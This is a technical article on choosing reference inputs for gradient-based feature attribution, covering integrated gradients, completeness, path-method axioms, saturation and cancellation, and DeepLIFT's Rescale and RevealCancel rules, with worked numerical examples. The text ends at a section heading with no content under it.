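# Choosing reference values for gradient-based feature attribution: constants, noise, blurring and learned references

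## What a reference input does in the calculation

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of numbers, called features (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or the entries in a patient's record), and computes an output, such as a score for the label "goldfinch". An attribution method then gives each feature its own score for how much it raised or lowered the output on that input.

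Many attribution methods for neural networks compare the input with a reference input, which most papers call the baseline. For a photograph, the reference might be an all-black image of the same size. The best known of these methods is integrated gradients, published in 2017. Its scores depend on the reference, sometimes heavily. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, warns that different references can produce qualitatively different explanations. Researchers have proposed many kinds of reference but have not agreed on one.

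### Why credit needs a comparison

A prediction alone does not determine how much each feature contributed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a model with *d* features has *d* unknown scores but only one output to divide among them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Narrowing them down requires another constraint.

Attribution usually starts with the gradient, which contains one partial derivative per feature. Each partial derivative measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone increases by a tiny amount. For a neural network, standard software computes them all in one backward pass. In a linear model, the partial derivatives are the coefficients, and practitioners commonly multiply each coefficient by the feature's value and read the product as that feature's contribution.

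Even this simple product compares the input with zero, so it depends on where the scale puts zero. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient *w* on temperature and the day is 20 °C. The temperature's contribution is 20*w*. In kelvin, it is roughly 293*w*, although the model makes the same predictions once its constant term has absorbed the shift. The first figure is the contribution relative to the freezing point of water, and the second is relative to absolute zero.

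In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace the need for a comparison to the way people assign blame. When people blame a cause, they imagine what would have happened without it. For example, someone who says that frost killed the plant means that the plant would have lived without the frost.

It is hard to say what it means for a feature to be absent from a network's input, a question that papers on the subject call the problem of missingness. In cooperative game theory, from which integrated gradients descends, a player either joins a coalition or stays out, and the game has a value in both cases. Most networks, however, cannot process an input with arbitrary gaps, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another. A reference input is one answer to the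 problem, with one reference value for each feature.

### The formula and its two factors

Write *F* for the model's output, *x* for the input under explanation and *x′* for the reference input. Integrated gradients assigns feature *i* the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\times\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The first factor is the difference from reference, the feature's actual value minus its reference value. The second is an average slope. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. With a black reference image, for example, the photograph gradually brightens from black to full brightness. The integral averages the partial derivative for feature *i* along this line. Averaging matters because the network's slope at the input itself can be close to zero even for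 a feature that strongly affects the output, a condition known as saturation.

Treating α as time shows why the two factors are multiplied. Feature *i* moves from its reference value to its actual value at the constant speed *x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ. Slope times speed is the rate at which the feature is changing the output at each moment, and the integral adds up these changes along the path.

The reference affects both factors in the calculation. The first factor uses each feature's own reference value, so a feature that equals its reference value scores exactly zero, however steep the slope. The second factor depends on the reference values of all the features, because changing any one of them changes the direction of the line, and the slopes for every other feature are then taken at different points.

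The calculation can be done by hand for a model with two features and the output $F = x_1 x_2$. At the input (2, 3), the output is 6. The line from the reference (0, 0) to this input consists of the points (2α, 3α), with α going from 0 to 1. The slope for $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which is 3α and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the difference of 2 between the input and the reference gives 3. The slope for $x_2$ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by the difference of 3 also gives 3, so each feature receives half of the output.

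### Completeness, and the number of steps

The two scores add up to 6, exactly the change in output between reference and input. This holds in general, and the property goes by the name of completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

To prove this, let *g*(α) be the model's output at the point *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*). By the chain rule, the derivative of *g* is the sum over all features of slope times speed, and these products are the quantities that the method integrates. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of that derivative from 0 to 1 is *g*(1) − *g*(0), which equals *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*).

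Because of completeness, the scores are in the same units as the model's output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, interpret the size of a score as the amount of the output change that the feature accounts for, and its sign as the direction. If the output at the reference is close to zero, one can also treat the scores as shares of the output itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%.

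The proof requires the slopes to exist along the line, and for some functions they may not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The two features are equal at every point on the line, where the maximum has a kink, so the integral is undefined. If the reference is (0.01, 0) instead, $x_1$ is larger until the end of the line, so it gets 0.99 and $x_2$ gets nothing. With (0, 0.01), $x_2$ gets 0.99 and $x_1$ gets nothing. The example is contrived, but it shows that a change of 0.01 in the reference can determine which feature gets all the credit.

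For a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly. The method replaces it with a sum over *m* evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the true value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Completeness provides a check on *m*. If the sum of the scores is far from *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), *m* should be increased. In the product example with the reference (0, 0), the correct total is 6 and the approximate scores sum to 6 + 6/*m*. One step gives 12, twenty steps give 6.3 (an error of 5%), and a hundred give 6.06.

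The test detects only numerical error in the total. It can miss errors in individual scores because they can offset one another in the sum, and a badly chosen reference passes as easily as a good one.

### Other paths, and the axioms

Nothing in the proof of completeness needs the line to be straight. Let γ(α) be any smooth enough path that starts at the reference when α = 0 and ends at the input when α = 1, and give feature *i* the score

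$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha ,$$

where γᵢ′ is the speed at which the path moves feature *i*. Any method of this form is a path method, and integrated gradients is the one with the straight path. The total depends only on the two endpoints. The division among features depends on the route. In the product example, a path from (0, 0) that first raises $x_1$ to 2 and afterwards raises $x_2$ to 3 gives $x_1$ nothing, because the output stays at zero for as long as $x_2$ is zero, and gives $x_2$ all 6. Reverse the order and $x_1$ takes everything.

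Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a principled reason to prefer one method to another. They doubted that experiments could supply it, since every empirical test they could think of confused the faults of the attribution method with those of the model or with artefacts of tampering with the data. They therefore wrote down axioms, properties that a reasonable method ought to have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
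- Dummy: a feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that produce the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however differently their designers built them.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness, as above.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal scores.

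The mathematics comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several participants make demands on a joint project and must divide the bill. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 solution amounts to raising all the demands proportionally from zero and charging each participant the marginal cost of its own demand along the way. Each participant's total charge is the straight-line integral. Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem by Eric Friedman from this literature to conclude that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance together. They also proved that the straight-line method is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

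Both uniqueness claims turned out to be too strong. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that Friedman's theorem assumes costs that never fall as demand rises and shares that are never negative. A network's output can go down as well as up, and its features can have negative scores, so the theorem does not carry over. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that no feature may receive a negative score if no feature lowers the output anywhere as it moves from its reference value towards its actual value. The axioms then single out the class of averages over paths on which no feature ever turns back. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) constructs paths other than the straight line that also preserve symmetry, though it grants that they are artificial and that the straight line remains the simplest. The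 later paper by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restores uniqueness in four ways, each with a different set of axioms.

These repairs all concern the path. The theorems take both the reference and the input as given, and the axioms hold for any reference, so they cannot rule one out, let alone select one. This was not a problem in the original economic setting, where the reference is zero demand, which has a clear meaning and costs nothing. The cost-sharing mathematics applies to networks fairly well after some repair, but a black pixel or a blood pressure of zero is not an obvious zero point in the way that zero demand is.

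### One output, several divisions

In the earlier example of $F = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), moving the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores, although the output at the reference is still zero. The line from the reference to the input now runs through the points (1 + α, 3α). The slope for $x_1$ still averages 1.5, but its difference from the reference has shrunk to 1, so $x_1$ gets 1.5. The slope for $x_2$ is 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and its difference from the reference is 3, so $x_2$ gets 4.5. Its score has risen by half even though its own reference value has not changed.

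The same arithmetic for a few more references gives the following scores.

| Reference | Output at reference | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | −3 | 9 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Four of these references have an output of exactly zero, and all four sets of scores pass the completeness check. The scores differ in which feature mattered more, and in one case in the sign of $x_1$'s contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the same function at (1, 1), where the reference (0, 0) divides the output equally and (1, 0) gives everything to $x_2$. They conclude that both answers are valid because they answer different questions. With (4, 0) as the reference, the question is why the output is 6 at (2, 3) when it is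 0 at (4, 0), and lowering $x_1$ from 4 to 2 did keep the output lower than it would otherwise have been. Their conclusion seems right, but the user still has to decide which question to ask.

### What papers ask of a reference

The advice in the literature comes down to four requirements, and few papers ask for all of them.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a near-zero output, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. Related work asks for a neutral output, one that favours no class. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a near-zero output is not enough. A very slight change to an image of a microscope can produce a picture that the network gives a zero score for "elephant", and if that picture is the reference, its peculiarities show up in the explanation. So they also want the reference to carry no signal, as with a black image or an image of pure noise.

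The reference should also be plausible, meaning that it resembles something that could have appeared in the model's training data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on models of physical systems, notes that an explicit reference has the advantage of making clear what question is being asked, but cautions against references that could not physically occur, such as an average state that the system never reaches.

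The last is closeness to the input. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), written with medical data in mind, defines a "perfect counterfactual baseline" as one with a neutral prediction that differs from the input only in a minimal set of features, those responsible for the change in prediction. The paper then proves that all the attribution falls on those features. This follows almost immediately from the first factor in the formula, the difference from the reference, which is zero for every other feature. Finding the right set is the hard part, and there may be more than one. If an output of zero counts as neutral, the product example has two such references, (0, 3) and (2, 0). All the attribution goes to $x_1$ with the first and to $x_2$ with the second.

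These requirements conflict, because a reference close to the input keeps most of the input's signal, while a reference with no signal may be nothing like real data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), for example, ran integrated gradients with two references on networks that detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One was a flat line of zeros, which represents complete absence of signal. The other was random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which keeps the general statistics of a recording but destroys its patterns over time.

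Sometimes no reference is both neutral and plausible. Suppose that in the product example both features always lie between 1 and 4 in the training data. Every reference with an output of zero then lies outside that range. The reference (1, 1) is plausible, but its output is 1, so the feature scores of 2 and 3 account for only 5 of the model's output of 6.

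## Zero gradients and cancelling contributions

The main reason for comparing inputs with a reference was saturation, in which a feature that matters has a zero gradient. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both fix this in most cases. Cancellation is harder to fix. Contributions of opposite sign can offset each other inside the network, so that a feature's effect disappears from its score even when the method uses a reference.

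### Saturation

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below.

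Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has one feature and one such unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there, so the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0. Gradient times input, a common method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, also gives 0. Yet the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if *x* had been 0. Integrated gradients with the reference 0 averages the slope from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference from the reference, 2, gives a score of 1.

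Removing features one at a time does not solve the problem either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which sets out DeepLIFT in its current form, uses a version with two inputs, $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$, at the point (1, 1). Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough on its own. Removing one feature at a time would therefore assign zero importance to both, whereas integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each of them 0.5.

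A unit can also carry information when its output is zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first DeepLIFT paper, gives an example in which a hidden ReLU has the value 2 at the reference (0, 0) and 0 at the input (−1, −1). This change lowers the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients for both features are zero at the input, but DeepLIFT assigns one third of the drop to the first feature and two thirds to the second.

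Saturation is common in large image networks. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tracked the output of three networks along the straight line from a plain grey image to a photograph, for 2,500 ImageNet photographs. On average, the score for the correct label had covered 90% of its total rise after 28% of the line in Inception-v3, 38% in ResNet-50 and 49% in VGG-19. The photograph, where a plain gradient measures the slope, therefore usually lies well inside a flat stretch.

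### Thresholding

Gradient times input has a related fault where the slope jumps. For a single ReLU with a bias of −10, *y* = ReLU(*x* − 10), the score is 0 at *x* = 9.99. At *x* = 10.01 the slope is 1 and the score is 10.01, although the output is only 0.01. The score leaves out the bias's contribution of −10 because the bias is not a feature.

A feature that barely crosses the threshold thus jumps to a large score and can outrank features that changed the output far more. With a reference of 0, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give *x* a score of 0.01, and the score grows smoothly from there.

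### DeepLIFT step by step

DeepLIFT starts by running the network twice, once on the input and once on the reference input, and recording the value of every unit each time. These values are the unit's activations, and the ones from the second run are its reference activations. For a unit *t* with reference activation *t*⁰, the difference from reference is Δ*t* = *t* − *t*⁰. The method then divides the change in the output among the units that feed into it, subject to the condition

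$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t ,$$

where $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ is the contribution of unit $x_i$ to the change in *t*. Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta. It is completeness under another name, applied to hidden units as well as to the output.

To pass contributions back through many layers, DeepLIFT converts each one into a multiplier, the contribution per unit of difference:

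$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

A multiplier resembles a partial derivative but covers a finite step instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also combine in the same way as derivatives. If a feature *x* feeds two hidden units, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and these feed the output *z*, DeepLIFT multiplies along each route and adds the products:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta z} = m_{\Delta x \Delta y_1} \times m_{\Delta y_1 \Delta z} + m_{\Delta x \Delta y_2} \times m_{\Delta y_2 \Delta z}.$$

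With more hidden units, the sum has one product for each.

One backward pass through the network therefore gives the multiplier of every feature, and a feature's score is its multiplier times its difference from reference. DeepLIFT uses three rules to define the multipliers for different kinds of operation.

The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so $\Delta y = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$. The contribution of $x_i$ is $w_i \Delta x_i$, and its multiplier is the weight $w_i$. The rule also sums the positive and negative contributions separately, giving $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$.

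The Rescale rule covers a nonlinear function *f* with a single input *x*. There is only one possible recipient of the credit, so the multiplier is the ratio of the two differences:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{f(x) - f(x^0)}{x - x^0}.$$

When Δ*x* is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

In the saturated example, *x* goes from the reference 0 to 2, so 1 − *x* goes from 1 to −1, and the Linear rule gives a multiplier of −1. The ReLU's output changes from 1 to 0 while its input changes by −2, so the Rescale rule gives a multiplier of −1/−2 = 0.5. Subtracting the ReLU's output from 1 gives another multiplier of −1. The product of the three multipliers is 0.5, and multiplying it by *x*'s difference from reference, 2, gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients.

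This agreement arises because both methods average slopes. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the derivative of each nonlinear function replaced by an average slope. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network, whereas DeepLIFT averages at each unit separately and multiplies the averages. The two can disagree because a product of averages does not generally equal the average of the products, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass instead of the dozens or hundreds that integrated gradients needs.

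The saturation and thresholding failures above both depend on a bias, the 1 in 1 − *x* and the −10 in *x* − 10. In a ReLU network without biases, the Rescale rule with an all-zero reference reduces exactly to gradient times input. So does integrated gradients, because scaling the input up from zero scales every unit by the same factor, and no ReLU switches on or off along the way.

The final layer can saturate as well. Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the sigmoid's input is $x_1 + x_2$ and the reference is (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (50, 0), the output is almost 1 and $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100), the output is still almost 1, but each feature gets 0.25. The score of $x_1$ has halved although its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the sigmoid's input instead of its output.

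### Cancellation and the RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule gives every input to a nonlinear unit the same multiplier, whether the input pushed the unit up or down. If the pushes cancel, they all get nothing. The standard example is the smaller of two numbers, which a network can compute with one ReLU:

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2).$$

For the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. Inside the network, $i_1 - i_2$ goes from 0 to −2, and the ReLU stays at 0. Its multiplier under the Rescale rule is therefore 0/−2 = 0. Only the direct connection from $i_1$ contributes, so the scores are 1 for $i_1$ and 0 for $i_2$. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because $i_1$ is smaller than $i_2$ along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the slope for $i_2$ is zero throughout.

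The third rule, RevealCancel, keeps the upward and downward pushes apart. It asks how much the positive part Δ*x*⁺ changes the unit's output before the negative part arrives, and how much it changes the output afterwards, and takes the average. The negative part gets the same treatment:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+) - f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\big],$$

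$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^++\Delta x^-) - f(x^0+\Delta x^+)\big].$$

Each part now has its own multiplier, Δ*y*⁺/Δ*x*⁺ or Δ*y*⁻/Δ*x*⁻. In the example, the positive part is +1, from $i_1$, and the negative part is −3, from $i_2$. The positive part raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1 if it is added first, but changes nothing if it is added after the negative part, since the output is 0 for inputs of both −3 and −2. Its average effect is therefore 0.5. The negative part changes nothing if it is added first and lowers the output from 1 to 0 if it is added second, so its average effect is −0.5.

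The network subtracts the ReLU from $i_1$, so these contributions change sign on the way to the output. The score of $i_1$ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the score of $i_2$ is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

RevealCancel separates the inputs to each unit into only two groups. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) traces the difference between RevealCancel and Rescale to how they divide the joint effects of inputs from opposite groups. Within each group, RevealCancel divides credit proportionally, as Rescale does.

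### Which answer is right for the minimum

RevealCancel's averaging comes from the Shapley value, a method of dividing a payoff among the players in a cooperative game. To apply it to features, we switch them from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and credit each with the change in output it causes. The Shapley value averages these credits over all possible orders. For the minimum at (1, 3), switching $i_1$ first changes nothing, and switching $i_2$ afterwards raises the output to 1, so $i_2$ gets all the credit. In the other order, $i_1$ gets all the credit, so each feature averages 0.5.

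Integrated gradients gives everything to $i_1$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call the critical variable, though they consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. At (1, 3), a small increase in $i_1$ would raise the output but a small increase in $i_2$ would not, so $i_1$ is the bottleneck. However, setting $i_2$ to zero would also reduce the output to zero, which its score of 0 doesn't reflect. Someone who wants to know what is holding the output down would therefore prefer the integrated gradients result, while the other result is better for finding which features the output needed.

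The axioms do not settle it. Symmetry preservation does not apply, because the two features have different values.

The zero attribution for $i_2$ also depends on the reference. Changing the reference value of $i_1$ from 0 to 0.5 leaves the output at the reference at zero, but $i_2$ is now the smaller number for the first fifth of the line and receives credit there.

| Reference | Rescale and integrated gradients | RevealCancel |
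|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.25, 0.75) |

When a function returns the larger of two numbers, integrated gradients from zero gives the smaller one a score of zero. *IG2* (2024) makes the same kind of repair here, changing both the reference and the path so that the smaller number gets a nonzero score.

### The original experiments

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on two small problems. The first used MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and one fully connected layer, which combines the results. The network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. As the reference, they used an all-zero image, which matches the black background.

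The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for instance an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, the researchers subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the network's output had shifted towards the target digit, using 1,000 images for each comparison.

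DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted it the most among the backpropagation methods, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input. Doubling the number of steps from 5 to 10 made no difference, so coarse integration is an unlikely explanation. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and thresholding are uncommon on MNIST. The experiment supports separating positive from negative contributions, but it provides little evidence about the choice of reference, because integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both used zero and gradient times input implicitly compares with zero.

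The second problem came from genomics. Certain proteins regulate genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only the GATA1 motif, a quarter only the TAL1 motif, and a quarter neither. The network made three yes-or-no predictions for each sequence: whether it contained both motifs, whether it contained the GATA1 motif, and whether it contained the TAL1 motif.

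The reference gave each position the background frequencies of the letters, 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. The network accepts these fractional values, although no real sequence has them. Averaging over shuffled copies of each sequence also gave sensible results.

A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 question and the question about both, and low scores for the GATA1 question. It should also score stronger motif matches higher. With gradient times input, scores instead jumped abruptly at a certain match strength and barely differed among stronger matches, as thresholding would predict.

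Predicting whether both motifs are present is a logical "and", which behaves like the minimum. Cancellation occurred on this task, and gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale occasionally gave clear TAL1 motifs a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

### When RevealCancel passes on noise

For DNA, the best DeepLIFT variant used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. It gave cleaner scores than using RevealCancel in every layer, which worked best on MNIST. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the early units detect motifs, and that input that doesn't trigger a detector is probably noise.

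Suppose such a detector is a ReLU that fires only when its evidence exceeds 2. Random letters supply +3 of evidence for a motif and −3 against it, so the total is 0 and the detector outputs 0, as it does at the reference. The Rescale rule assigns 0 to both the positive and the negative evidence. RevealCancel takes into account the effect of the +3 alone, which would have raised the output to 1, and assigns 0.5 to the positive evidence and −0.5 to the negative.

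These are the same figures that the ReLU produced in the minimum example, where they revealed a real dependence on $i_2$. In both cases the unit outputs zero at the reference and at the input because a negative term outweighs the positive contribution. RevealCancel cannot distinguish the two cases, so the user has to judge which layers contain noise and which contain meaningful cancellation.

### What later work found

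Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on digits, photographs and film reviews. They removed random sets of features and measured how closely the sum of the removed features' scores tracked the change in output. They found that DeepLIFT with Rescale and integrated gradients gave very similar results in most settings, and they recommend DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of integrated gradients. For one MNIST network, the gradient at the input was close to the average gradient for each feature, which fits the earlier finding that integration did not help there. They did not test RevealCancel.

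The approximation failed in a recurrent network, a type that reads text word by word and multiplies activations together. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain such products. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\times\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (3, 2) with the reference (0, 0), both factors are 2 and the output is 4, but the version of DeepLIFT that they analysed gives each feature 4, for a total of 8, which violates completeness. The 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a separate rule for products, in which each factor's multiplier is the other factor's reference value plus half of that other factor's difference from reference. That rule gives each feature 2 in this example.

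*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) reports that the mixture of rules from the DNA experiment became the default in the DeepLIFT software, and the paper also got its best results with that mixture. But Koenen and Wright made Rescale the default in their package for the R programming language, described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). Two users who report DeepLIFT scores with the same reference may therefore have used different rules.

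*When Explanations Lie* (2019) found that many methods that alter the backward pass converge, as the signal moves back through the layers, towards scores that hardly depend on the network's later layers. DeepLIFT avoids this because its Linear rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and a variant without this interaction did converge.

Later results on simulated DNA are less encouraging than the original ones. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) trained a standard network on TAL1 and GATA1 motifs and explained five sequences with integrated gradients, a form of DeepLIFT that averages over several references, and a test that mutates one letter at a time. The network's accuracy was nearly perfect, but the scores were so noisy that the motifs were hard to locate, and the methods sometimes disagreed about whether a true motif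 raised or lowered the output. Five sequences from one network are a small sample, and the paper is promoting an alternative design. Still, *BaGGLS* (2025) also describes integrated gradients scores on synthetic DNA as noisy, and proposes a statistical model to extract the motif interactions from them.

### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection to DeepLIFT, that it violates implementation invariance. Their example consists of two networks:

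$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output zero, so the two networks agree on every input. At (3, 1) with the reference (0, 0), both output 1, and integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for *f* and (2, −1) for *g*. Its scores differ because *f* subtracts 1 from the combined total, which halves both scores, while *g* subtracts 1 from $x_1$ before combining the features, which lowers only the score for $x_1$.

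RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks in this pair, but it is not invariant in general. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (3, 1) with the same reference, it gives (2.5, −0.5). If a linear unit first computes $x_1 - x_2$ and passes the result to the ReLU as a single input, every prediction stays the same, but the scores become (3, −1) because the positive and negative parts merge before they reach the ReLU.

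This problem can arise in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and training may end at any of them. An engineer might also merge two linear layers to save time, without changing any prediction. In either case, DeepLIFT's explanation could change although the model's behaviour does not. This is a weakness if the user wants to know how the output depends on the features, but it matters less if they want to know how one particular network computes its output, since the network's internal arrangement is then part of the answer.

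### A reference on the flat stretch

No rule can recover a saturated feature if the reference lies on the same flat stretch as the input. The first example, with *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) and *x* = 2, has only one feature, so any method that satisfies completeness must score it as *f*(2) minus the output at the reference.

| Reference | Output at reference | Score of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
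| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

With the reference 1.5, the input still differs from the reference by 0.5, but the slope is zero from 1.5 to 2, so the score is zero, as it was with the plain gradient. The same happens in the two-input version at (1, 1) with the reference (1, 0), where the first input alone brings the output to 1 and both features score zero. The completeness check passes because the output is the same at the reference and the input.

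On the flat stretch, individual features in a large network can still have sizeable slopes, but these nearly cancel when added together. Miglani and colleagues measured the effect on integrated gradients by splitting the line from grey to photograph where the output had covered 90% of its rise, and computing the scores from each part separately. The scores from the second part are identical to those that integrated gradients would give with the faded photograph at the split as the reference, so the experiment also tests a reference on the flat stretch.

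Those scores account for only 10% of the change in output, but in Inception-v3 their overall magnitude was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part, and they looked much noisier. Miglani and colleagues also compared the effect on the output of removing the highest-ranked pixels with that of removing the lowest-ranked pixels. A larger gap between the two effects means a better ranking. The gap was 0.28 for the first part, 0.16 for the second and 0.25 for the full line, and the order was the same in the other two networks. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also judged the gradients from saturated regions to be lower in quality than those from the region where the output changes.

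A reference with a near-zero output makes the scores add up to the prediction. It also usually starts the line below the rise in the output, so the line crosses the region where the features affect the output. The rest of the line can still run along the flat stretch, which contributed most of the noise in these networks.

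## Constant references: zero, black, the mean and the farthest value

The easiest way to get a near-zero output is to set every feature to zero, which for most photographs means a black image. Ancona and colleagues point out that if no unit has a bias and every nonlinear function maps zero to zero, as ReLU does, an all-zero input produces zeros in every layer and an output of zero for every class. Real networks have biases, but their output at zero is often still small. Ancona and colleagues call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

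Sundararajan and colleagues chose black for other reasons. A black image is a valid input, people see it as a picture with no objects in it, and attributions computed against it may show edges more cleanly than those computed against noise. They used it for photographs and retinal scans. For their molecule network, they used a reference with the features of every atom and atom pair set to zero.

Whether a reference passes the check for a near-zero output depends on the number of classes. If a classifier turns equal outputs into equal probabilities, a perfectly neutral reference gets 0.1% for each of 1,000 classes, which is close to zero. With only two classes, it gets 50% for each and fails the check.

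### Zero as an unstated reference

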